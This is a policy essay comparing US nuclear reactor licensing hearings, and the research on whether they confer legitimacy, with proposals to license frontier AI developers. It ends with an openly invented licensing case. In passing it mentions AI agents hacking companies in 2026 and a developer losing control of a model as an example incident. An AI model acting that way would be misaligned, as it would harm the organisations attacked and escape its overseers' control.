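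Accident statistics can't show whether hearings make reactors safer, because serious accidents are too rare. Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit that labor unions fought up to the Supreme Court, had one in October 1966, when a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The accident did not release dangerous amounts of radiation. The unions were right that the reactor could fail, but a better hearing might not have found the plate.

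Settlements hide some of what intervenors win. When a company agrees to install better equipment and the intervenor withdraws her contention, the board never decides who was right, so a researcher who counts decisions will find one fewer contested issue and no win for the intervenor. Some of the contentions that dropped out at Shearon Harris may have ended this way. Comanche Peak is unusual because the terms became public. In 1988 the company agreed to pay about $10 million to the citizens' group and to former workers who had reported problems, and gave the group a seat on a committee that reviewed the plant's safety.

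The 2026 rule may make part of the question easier to study. Hearings now often come before the staff's safety reports, so researchers will be able to check whether those reports address problems that intervenors raised.

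## Do the hearings make licensing decisions more legitimate?

A hearing might give someone who lives near a reactor a reason to accept its license, even if the hearing changes nothing about the reactor. She can argue against a risk before the NRC imposes it on her, and the company and the NRC staff have to answer her on a public record. The judges have also taken no part in the review she is challenging.

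Any of this can fail in practice, so whether a hearing deserves her acceptance depends on how the NRC runs it. Researchers have mostly studied whether people think a procedure was fair and go along with the result. Scholars call this sociological legitimacy, and it is easier to measure than whether a procedure deserves acceptance.

### Do losers accept a decision because the procedure was fair?

In the classic experiments, from the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker had students play rival advertising companies, one of which was accused of spying on the other. The students then took part in a mock trial whose verdict the researchers had fixed in advance. In some trials each side had its own lawyer, and in others a single investigator presented the evidence for both. Students with their own lawyer rated the trial as fairer and were more satisfied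 with the verdict, even when they lost. In their book *Procedural Justice* (1975), they concluded that people will let a judge decide if they keep control over how their case is presented.

If that holds for reactors, the NRC made its decisions harder for the losing side to accept when it gave judges most of the questioning in 2004. But the students had nothing serious at stake, and their lawyers were evenly matched.

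For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler studied real disputes by interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents, and about 800 of them again a year later. People who thought the police or courts had treated them fairly kept more respect for those authorities, even when they disliked the result. The residents cared about being able to state their case and about whether officials seemed honest, neutral and polite. Interviews like these are weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because people angry about losing may remember the procedure as worse than it was.

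In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the decision, some only after hearing it, and some not at all. Those who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A regulator could therefore make people feel more fairly treated by holding a hearing that had no effect on its decision, even though the hearing would give them no more reason to accept that decision.

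Later work has also found a smaller effect. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found across many experiments that people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked it than on how officials had made it.

### A test with a federal agency

The best recent American evidence comes from *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, in which Feinstein and Walters ran two experiments with about 5,800 people, split evenly between Trump and Harris voters. In the first, participants read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the agency's procedure. Participants then rated the agency on eight qualities, including fairness, accountability and trustworthiness, and the researchers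 averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

| What the agency did | Average rating | Gain over no participation |
|---|---|---|
| Decided without the public | 4.42 | – |
| Invited written comments | 4.57 | 0.15 |
| Had an official comment on the public's behalf | 4.75 | 0.33 |
| Consulted a panel of ordinary people | 4.76 | 0.34 |
| Sought comments from a balanced range of people | 4.88 | 0.46 |
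| Had interested groups try to agree on a proposal | 4.88 | 0.46 |
| Did that, then invited written comments | 5.05 | 0.63 |

The largest gain was about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a few sentences. The gain from merely inviting comments was not statistically significant. Trump and Harris voters responded similarly.

In the second experiment, 1,800 people chose between pairs of procedures that also differed in how much time they added, from four months to eight and a half years. Participants still preferred talks among interested groups to a quick decision by the agency alone, even when the talks added more than four years. They preferred the panel of ordinary people to the quick decision only when the panel added less than about two years.

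These results suggest that Americans will accept considerable delay for the right kind of participation. They are less helpful on whether people accept decisions that go against them, because participants never learned what the agency decided. Pilots' retirement also doesn't threaten anyone's home the way a reactor might. No version included anything like a licensing board. In the most popular procedure, opponents sought agreement with a mediator's help, whereas in a contested hearing they litigate.

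Feinstein and Walters describe two earlier studies that bear more directly on the argument for hearings. Edward Stiglitz found that people were more satisfied with a decision, and thought it fairer and more honest, when the decision-maker gave reasons, particularly if a court might review them. Feinstein found that relying on experts raised an agency's perceived legitimacy more than inviting comments did. If the same is true of reactors, the NRC staff's review may increase public acceptance more than any hearing would.

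### Evidence from environmental and nuclear decisions

In 2008 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies and unconnected to the nuclear regulator, reviewed the research on public participation in environmental decisions. It concluded that when agencies do participation well, it improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and can build trust. Participation done badly can leave people more distrustful than before. The panel advised agencies to start early, fund the process adequately, be clear about its purpose and commit to using what they learn.

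Much of the evidence came from case studies, including 239 collected by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford. Most of these involved advisory committees, negotiations or public meetings rather than trials before judges, and a case study can't show what would have happened without participation. Still, the panel's advice is a useful standard. A contested hearing has a clear purpose, and the judges have to rule on what they hear. But under the old rules, the evidence usually came late, and neighbors got no funding for experts such as hydrologists.

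Few studies examine reactor hearings themselves. The closest is still Ebbin and Kasper's 1974 study. They called the process a failure, but they did not compare towns that had a hearing with towns that didn't. Righetti and colleagues note that scholars have studied nuclear waste sites much more than reactors. They cite a Canadian study in which residents thought the participation procedures favored approval of the site and shut out marginalized groups.

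Righetti and colleagues take a more favorable view of reactor licensing. They argue that the rules on standing, and the division of power between federal and state authorities, give the most influence to those with the most at stake. They conclude that a project that wins every approval "should represent a robust social accord". That conclusion is about how the law is designed, but a petitioner whose contention fails because she cited the wrong section of the application is unlikely to feel that she was part of an accord.

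### Bagley's objection

Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that agencies' legitimacy depends much less on procedure than lawyers often claim. He writes that people respect an agency that seems capable, informed, prompt, responsive and fair, and that procedure is only one way to become so. Procedure can also take up staff time, shift power from experts to lawyers and stop the agency from doing its job. An agency may lose more respect by failing to deliver what the public wants than it gains from careful procedures.

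Bagley's main examples are the Federal Reserve and the Defense Department, which do not have to follow many of the usual procedural rules. In a 2018 survey, 63 percent of Americans had a favorable view of the Federal Reserve and 19 percent an unfavorable one. Public confidence in the military has stayed high for decades. Bagley also complains that the usual defense of procedure is impossible to disprove. If following a rule shows that an agency is conscientious, then following a slower and more expensive rule shows it even better, and the delay and expense become reasons to keep the rule.

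This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks more procedure always means more legitimacy, but it fits contested reactor hearings less well. A national poll on the Federal Reserve measures its general reputation, while the NRC has to justify a particular risk to the people who live beside a reactor. Bagley allows that formal procedures may help when an individual's personal rights are at issue, and he directs most of his skepticism at corporations that fight regulation. A reactor's neighbor is much closer to that individual than to those corporations. The argument's strength also depends on how much hearings stop the NRC from delivering results, and the record since 2012 suggests that they have seldom been the reason a reactor wasn't built.

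Feinstein and Walters present their experiments partly as an answer to Bagley, since their participants did value procedure. But Bagley says most people know nothing about administrative procedure, and the experiments told every participant about it. Both can be right, because a procedure may improve the opinion of those who hear about it and do nothing for the agency's reputation with everyone else. Hearings would then be valuable mainly to the people near a plant, who are most likely to know that a hearing took place.

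### Complaints from the intervenors' side

Intervenors have their own reason to doubt that the hearings confer legitimacy: the important decisions seem to be made beforehand. This complaint dates back to the first hearings. In June 1956 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking for the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, while his agency was still reviewing the application. The following year John Jennings, who led a paperworkers' local that had intervened in the case, told Congress he worried that if the company spent $40 million on construction and the AEC then found the reactor unsafe, the AEC might let it run anyway because of the money.

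Until December 2026, intervenors could say much the same about the staff's review, because the staff normally finished it before the evidentiary hearing. Companies sometimes fix problems before the board rules, but an intervenor who loses and never sees the repairs can't know this. The final rule moves hearings earlier, which should help.

The difference in resources is harder to excuse. The same rules bind both sides, which is fair in one sense, but if the neighbor loses because she could afford one expert and the company could afford ten, the result is weak evidence of who was right. Some other countries fund intervenors for this reason.

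Hearings may leave some opponents angrier than if they had been excluded. A protester who is kept out can blame the system for ignoring her, but an intervenor may spend a year and her savings on the case and then lose because she had no expert.

### A hearing that nobody asked for

The mandatory hearing is a test of these ideas because it was held even when no one opposed the application. Its supporters in 1957 wanted legitimacy in a broad sense. Senator Clinton Anderson, who wrote the bill, said the AEC should "do its business out of doors". A group of lawyers meeting at the University of Michigan had recommended hearings on every application during the industry's "developmental period", to promote public understanding and acceptance. Congressional staff thought an uncontested hearing would take about a day.

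*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023), a Columbia University study that recommends abolishing the hearing requirement, recounts its history. It quotes Harold Green, a former AEC lawyer, who in 1968 described most of the early hearings as "pro forma". The company and the AEC staff had usually settled the safety questions beforehand and came only to build a record in favor of the permit.

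The hearing on December 12, 2017, for two new reactors at Turkey Point, in Florida, shows how the procedure had come to work by then. A licensing board had already dealt with the contested issues, and the NRC staff had spent about 89,000 hours on their review and held some 80 public meetings and conference calls. At the hearing, three commissioners listened to about three hours of presentations by the company and the staff and asked questions for about 90 minutes, but the public could not ask any. One commissioner asked about objections from the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Park Service, and whether the company had been cautious enough in assuming that the sea would rise by one foot.

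The technical staff spent 5,591 hours preparing for that session, at a cost of about $1.5 million, not counting the lawyers or the company's own work. The project was the fifth to use the same reactor design.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (2023) looked at the whole record and found, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, that mandatory hearings had delayed licenses by an average of six months and had no effect on the NRC's review. The laboratory develops reactors for the Department of Energy, and E&E News' *DOE-led nuclear licensing gains traction under Trump* reports that its leaders have since proposed that the department, with their help, license advanced reactors in the NRC's place. The laboratory is therefore not neutral, but nobody seems to have produced a case in which a mandatory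 hearing changed the outcome. NRC staff may have prepared more carefully because the commissioners would question them, but that wouldn't show up in a study like this.

Would the public have minded losing it? Norman and Burns (2024), in *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings*, say not. Their evidence is testimony from July 2023, when the head of the NRC's staff told a House subcommittee that abolition "would not significantly affect public confidence". He had run the staff whose work the hearings checked, and he was giving an opinion, with no survey behind it. (Burns, a former NRC chairman, also helped write the Columbia study, so the two publications are not independent of each other.)

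He was probably right. People could speak at many of the earlier meetings but not at this hearing, so probably few of them missed it. For 60 years the law required this public ceremony to build confidence, yet its critics could plausibly say that nobody would notice if it stopped. That counts against the hearing as much as it reassures us about ending it.

### What the public gained and lost in 2026

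Only Congress can repeal the mandatory hearing, but the Atomic Energy Act doesn't specify what must happen at one. The NRC moved to hearings based entirely on written submissions in 2024 and went much further in 2026.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took the first step in April, when it issued the rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). Since 1972, whoever presided at a mandatory hearing had been required to decide whether the environmental review was adequate and to weigh independently whether the agency should issue the permit. The Atomic Energy Commission had added those duties after losing the Calvert Cliffs case. The new rule removed the duties starting May 15, on the ground that no statute required them.

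The second step was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), which took effect on June 8. The hearing is now a public meeting near the proposed site, about 30 days after the NRC accepts an application for review. NRC staff run it, with a facilitator from inside the agency. The staff and the company may speak for up to an hour combined. Members of the public then have up to three hours to comment and ask questions, for no more than five minutes at a time, which leaves room for 36 people if each uses the full five minutes. The staff answer what they can at the meeting and publish answers to the rest. People can send written comments for two more weeks.

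The neighbor benefits from the meeting because she can ask the staff about the river before they have made up their minds, without needing standing, a lawyer or a contention. The meeting could also help her decide whether to seek a contested hearing, which the policy still allows her to do. If the NRC announces the meeting and the opportunity to request a hearing at the same time, as it may, she will have about a month after the meeting to finish a petition on the Standard track and about two weeks on the Focused track.

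She also loses the old hearing, at which the staff had a finished review to defend and someone above them had to decide publicly whether it was good enough. At the new one, the staff can explain how they plan to study the flood risk, but not yet why they accepted the company's answer. Nobody has to rule on her question. The policy says only that the staff should take comments into account "as appropriate".

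Replacing the old hearing, where most people could only watch, with a meeting where they can speak looks like an improvement for them. It also fits the National Research Council panel's advice that agencies involve the public early. But the new meeting is mostly open comment, which did the least for an agency's reputation in the airline experiments. There is also less outside scrutiny of the staff's work when nobody requests a contested hearing. Advocates of abolishing the old hearing had cited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as a reason it was unnecessary, but in November the NRC narrowed that committee's role too.

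The NRC made both changes without asking for comments. It explained in June that asking for them was "not in the public interest", partly because the new meetings would be open to the public. The neighbor can therefore comment freely on a reactor, although she had no say in the form of the hearing.

The change hasn't satisfied those who want the requirement gone. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) still proposed abolishing it in July, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* reports that bills to repeal it are before both houses of Congress.

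### Will faster, less open licensing cost the industry public trust?

Some supporters of nuclear power fear that the wider push for speed will backfire. President Trump told the Energy and Defense Departments to approve some reactors under their own authority. A few months later, former NRC chair Christopher Hanson wrote in *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation* (2025) that these departments start with "a deficit of trust and legitimacy" because they don't let the public read the technical documents and challenge the conclusions, as the NRC does. Unless the public can do this, he expects justified opposition from residents and their elected officials.

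He cites no study that measures the effect, and he says himself that public support for nuclear power has never been higher. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Making Nuclear Regulatory Reform Durable* says research consistently links acceptance of nuclear power to trust in the government and the regulator, but it doesn't name the research. Even if the link is solid, acceptance may partly cause the trust, since people who like nuclear power have less reason to distrust those who approve it.

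There is less evidence that openness builds trust. The Center's example is Japan, where confidence in the regulator collapsed after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and has not fully recovered. But the accident came first, and Japan's parliamentary inquiry blamed it on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Fukushima is good evidence that a regulator needs to be independent and competent, but weak evidence that towns would trust a careful regulator less if it held fewer hearings. The airline experiments do suggest that people think worse of an agency that decides alone, but by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and they didn't involve a reactor near people's homes.

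The people making this argument don't defend every hearing. As chairman in 2024, Hanson ordered the review that led the NRC to reduce the mandatory hearing to written filings. The Center on Global Energy Policy wants Congress to abolish that hearing but keep contested ones. Both evidently think public trust depends on people being able to read and challenge the evidence. If they are right, the shorter deadlines for contested hearings threaten that trust more than the end of the old mandatory hearing does.

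## Should the public have a part in licensing frontier AI developers?

As of December 2026, no US law requires a company to get a federal license before it trains or releases a frontier AI model, but the government has begun to approve models anyway. Roll Call (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order around the start of June that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this made government approval of new models a formal practice.

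Suppose a hospital administrator in Ohio fears that the next model will help criminals break into her hospital's computers. If she lived near a planned reactor, the NRC would publish a notice, put the company's application on a public docket and give her a deadline for objecting. When officials make a private request to an AI company, she gets none of these, and there may be no formal order for a court to review. She would probably have more say under a licensing law than she has now, if Congress gave people like her a role in the process.

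### What the bills would give outsiders

Three bills would replace this improvised practice with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles reactor licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers and set no binding federal standards.

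Congress can create these powers over developers without letting outsiders contest how the agency uses them. It did so with medicines: a company can ask for a hearing if the Food and Drug Administration proposes to refuse its drug, but a patient who objects to an approval has no such right. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "strong government oversight and due process" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Due process in a law of this kind usually means that a company can contest an order against it.

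If Congress passed a licensing law with no provisions for outsiders, the Administrative Procedure Act would still give them some part in the process. The agency would have to take public comments on most of its general rules. It would not have to hold a trial-type hearing on a particular license, because the Act requires one only where another statute calls for a hearing on the record. The hospital administrator might be able to sue after the agency issued a license, but she would have to show the court that the license was likely to harm her. The Act lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action go to court, whereas the law on reactor licenses allows only a "party aggrieved" to do so, a restriction that kept Texas out in 2025.

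The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows what a bill can offer short of a hearing. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it with Trahan but has not formally joined her revised version. The table compares the provisions on rules, reporting and registration in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with reactor licensing.

| What an outsider might want | July FRONTIER text | Reactor licensing |
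|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer publishes a report on a new model by the day of release | The NRC announces the application and a deadline for hearing requests |
| Comment | On the regulator's general rules | On general rules and during many environmental reviews |
| Documents | Safety frameworks, redacted audits and results of risk assessments | The public docket, plus disclosures to the parties |
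| Hearing | None in these provisions | On request, with standing and an admissible contention |
| Enforcement in court | By the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | A party can ask a court to review the license |

The timing of the notice is a serious limit. If a report appears on the day of release, the administrator learns what the company tested only when the model is already in use.

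She could also send the regulator a confidential report about a "critical safety incident", such as a developer losing control of a model. The official in charge "shall review" every report from a developer but only "may review" one from a member of the public. Her fear about the next model would not count as an incident, because nothing has happened yet.

The bill would license verifiers rather than developers. Developers would register, pay a fee and appear on a public list, without the regulator first finding that their models were safe. The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report to the regulator and the developer at least every six months.

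Earlier proposals also concentrated on what the regulator could do. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* as one way to enforce safety standards, and they wanted experts and other interested groups to help write those standards. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that called for an independent licensing body. The senators wanted people to be able to sue over harm caused by a model, but did not propose a hearing for outsiders before a model was licensed.

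In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules that drew on evidence about how AI was developing.

### What a member of the public can do now

There are no federal licensing rules to comment on, so outsiders have been trying to influence the bills. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan said criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, helped improve the FRONTIER Act. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said in November that he and his colleagues were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders". That gives Public Knowledge a real chance to contribute, while the hospital administrator can write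 to her representative.

People inside the companies have more protection. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that all three state frameworks for frontier AI include whistleblower protections and incident reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and it lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. The employee protections could help outsiders indirectly, just as two former employees helped the citizens' group at Comanche Peak.

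On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's Associated Press report, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The complaint rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices it calls unlawful include pursuing superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

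Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The nonprofits may be able to meet that test. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer on the ground that the association's staff had spent time fighting the insurer's policy.

Even so, the suit is a crude substitute for a licensing hearing, where the same groups could argue that one company had tested one model badly and the judges could order better tests. With no license to contest, the groups had few narrower claims to bring. They are asking a single judge, who has no technical colleagues or agency review to draw on, to freeze the work of five companies under a law about business practices.

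### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

The simplest argument for a public role is that a frontier model could hurt people who never agreed to the risk and may never use the model. The nonprofits rely on this argument in their complaint, and anyone who defends hearings for a reactor's neighbors relies on it too.

It shows that somebody should be accountable to those people, but not that they need a hearing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government and for independent evaluations, but not for a way to contest the government's decisions.

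The opposing view is that elected legislators should settle such questions. The Supreme Court took this view of nuclear power in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), which began when an environmental group challenged a reactor license. Justice Rehnquist wrote that Congress had chosen "to at least try nuclear energy", and that judges could not reopen that choice while reviewing an agency's work. The Court also held that judges generally may not make an agency add procedures that no law requires. Courts are therefore unlikely to require a hearing if Congress leaves it out of an AI licensing law.

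Rehnquist's argument is persuasive for the largest questions. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress should decide whether to do that, not three judges hearing a dispute about one model.

But legislators often leave hard choices to whoever applies the law. Under the July FRONTIER text, a private verifier would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophe means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The verifier would have to decide how small the chance of such an incident must be to justify a benefit such as faster drug research. An expert in testing models can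 estimate that chance, but has no special authority to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk.

Public comment on the rules is a better way to gather views on how much risk is acceptable than a contested hearing, because everyone's view counts equally and nobody should need an expert to state theirs. A contested hearing is more useful afterward, for deciding whether a developer's evidence meets the rule.

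### Who knows enough to object?

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. The groups that wrote to the Senate complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. A regulator might not be much better informed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed requirement for testing before release would be only as strong as the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill creates its regulator in a single line of the definitions. The bill then gives that official 180 days to write the main rules.

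A regulator in that position could use help from outsiders, but few of them can judge the evidence. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants competing professional verifiers who are accountable for results, according to another statement on Capitol Releases. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, describes himself as "far from an expert" and favors independent monitors inside the companies. Both would have specialists check the developers on the public's behalf.

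The reply is that a hearing requires the judges, not the public at large, to understand the evidence, after listening to any outsiders who have brought an expert. Those experts may need access to data as much as skill, as the scientists who helped reactor intervenors did.

Unlike critics of reactors, critics of AI can run their own experiments, because anyone with an account can test a released model and publish what goes wrong. If the license decision comes before release, though, outsiders can test the model in time only if the developer gives them early access. How much access it can safely give depends on what it needs to keep secret.

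### Captured regulators and self-interested objectors

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. A regulator that deals with the same five companies every week, and depends on them for information, may come to share their view of what is reasonable. The companies also try to shape the law. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

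Private verifiers add another way for this to happen. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer would hire its own verifier. The verifier would have to show that it was independent of the industry, and could lose its license if models it had approved proved too dangerous. But a verifier known to be strict might still find few customers.

In 1991, the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for capture that they called tripartism. They would give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same power to sue as the regulator. A regulator friendly to the company could then no longer quietly ignore a violation, because the group could act on its own. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that the company might win over the group too, or that the group might be too zealous to accept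 a sensible compromise. To address the first problem, they proposed letting other groups compete for the role.

Hearings don't draw a cross-section of the public, though. Experts and lawyers cost money, so Public Citizen is far more likely to appear than the hospital administrator. Nicholas Bagley's complaint that companies use procedure to fight regulation applies here too, since a developer could file an objection to delay a rival's model or to see the rival's documents. The industry is already nervous about disclosure. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data sharing in the bipartisan House bill could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

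A rival's objection may still be valid. In 1940 the Supreme Court let a radio station near Dubuque, Iowa, challenge a new competitor's license, reasoning that a business facing financial injury might be the only party with enough at stake to point out the agency's legal errors. Engineers at another AI company would probably spot a weak safety test sooner than any nonprofit could. Judges can check such a claim whatever its motive, so the better protection is to let the rival object but deny it access to its competitor's files.

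### Would hearings hold back the wrong companies?

President Trump wants rapid AI development to keep the United States ahead of China and has so far encouraged companies to police themselves, Swenson reports. Anyone who shares that aim has an obvious objection to hearings, which would slow the developers that obey American law while others carried on. But some heads of AI companies support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up, according to Swenson.

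The reactor record gives little reassurance about delay, because a finished AI model is ready to use almost at once, unlike a reactor that still has to be built. The model resembles the completed plants that worried the NRC in 1981, and nearly every day of a hearing held after it was finished would delay its use.

Hearings might also put candid developers at a disadvantage to secretive ones, because publishing failed tests gives a developer's opponents something specific to cite. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the same disclosures from every applicant, though it could do less about a developer abroad that never applies.

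### The case against licensing itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to licensing AI developers, with or without public hearings. In a 2023 essay, they argued that licensing was neither feasible nor effective against AI risks. The cost of building a model with given abilities keeps falling, so in time there would be too many capable developers for a government to control. Until then, licenses would protect the few companies that held them. If most products came to depend on those companies' models, a single flaw could affect all of those products.

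They would rather make society harder to damage, which in the administrator's case means fixing the hospital's computers. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this argument, favoring resilience over policies that try to limit who can build powerful AI. A public hearing would add a fair procedure, but in their view licensing would still be a bad policy.

Supporters of licensing can reply that they want to cover only the newest and most capable models, which few companies can afford to build. The July FRONTIER text applied its verification requirement only to developers that had spent at least $10 billion. This narrow scope addresses the worry about the number of developers for a while, and a delay of even a year or two would give hospitals time to prepare. It does less to address the worry about concentrated power. The cost of a contested case would be trivial for OpenAI but could ruin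 a startup, so hearings could strengthen the companies that Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep from becoming too powerful.

### What people want from AI regulation

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21 percent said too far. Most respondents had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (62 percent) or that companies would develop it responsibly (59 percent).

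In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. These surveys predate GPT-5.6 and the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents hacked companies and government websites, so opinion may have changed since. Hashim and colleagues report that a December 2026 poll by the publication Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

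All these questions are about how strict or how fast to be. A British survey came closer to the question of who decides. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents how far current decisions about AI represented their views and values, and half said they did not feel represented. People who feel left out, and who trust neither the companies nor the government to get AI right, have good reason to want someone else involved. But they may not want an advocacy group with a lawyer, and most would never file a contention themselves.

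## Would the reactor rules on standing, contentions and deadlines work for AI?

A worked example shows where the reactor rules fit AI and where they don't. Its company, model, licensing law and test results are invented.

### An invented application

Suppose Congress requires developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model, sets up an AI licensing office, and copies the hearing right from Section 189a. The office may grant a license only if it has "reasonable assurance" that the model will not seriously endanger the public. A developer called Larkfield applies for a license to release its model, Larkfield 3.

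The application contains a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for its stated uses. For the part on computer break-ins, Larkfield built 40 simulated networks, some modeled on hospitals, and told the model to break into each one. It succeeded twice. Larkfield concludes that the model would be little help to a criminal who wasn't already an expert, and says automatic filters will block most requests for such help.

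The office publishes its notice on March 1, 2027, and the hospital administrator in Ohio reads it. Under the Standard timetable in the NRC's 2026 final rule, she has until April 30 to ask for a hearing. A licensing board would rule on her petition by July 6 and, if it admitted her, decide the case by November 18.

### Could she show standing?

If Larkfield were building a reactor nearby, the administrator could establish standing by giving her address. The 50-mile presumption works because the danger from a reactor falls with distance. Larkfield 3 runs in data centers, but living near one doesn't make anyone more likely to suffer a break-in, so a hospital in Ohio is as exposed as one in Oregon or Portugal.

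She would therefore have to prove standing without the presumption. A break-in could hurt her hospital, but she can't show that one is imminent, and every other hospital faces the same risk. Causation is even harder to show, because a criminal would have to choose her hospital, use this model and get past its filters. Courts are reluctant to find standing when the harm depends on what strangers decide to do. Redress is doubtful too, because the criminal might use another company's model if the office refused the license. She would easily meet only the zone-of-interests requirement, since a law on dangerous models is plainly meant to protect their potential victims.

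To decide standing in reactor cases, the NRC assumes an accident and asks whom it would hurt. If a licensing board asked that about a frontier model, the answer could include anyone who has a bank account or might need a hospital. Harm shared that widely looks like the kind of general grievance that the NRC doesn't accept as grounds for standing.

However, the Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a concrete harm can support a lawsuit even if many people share it. The administrator faces a concrete harm because a criminal could shut down the network, whereas someone who opposes nuclear power on principle has only an opinion at stake.

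Courts have also sometimes granted standing over very small risks. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The added risk of skin cancer to any one person was tiny, but the estimates implied that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop the disease. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2009, when it refused, in a case about forests, to base standing on the probability that some unnamed member of a group would be harmed. The argument also requires an estimate of the risk, and there is no agreed way to calculate how many hospitals a model will help criminals attack.

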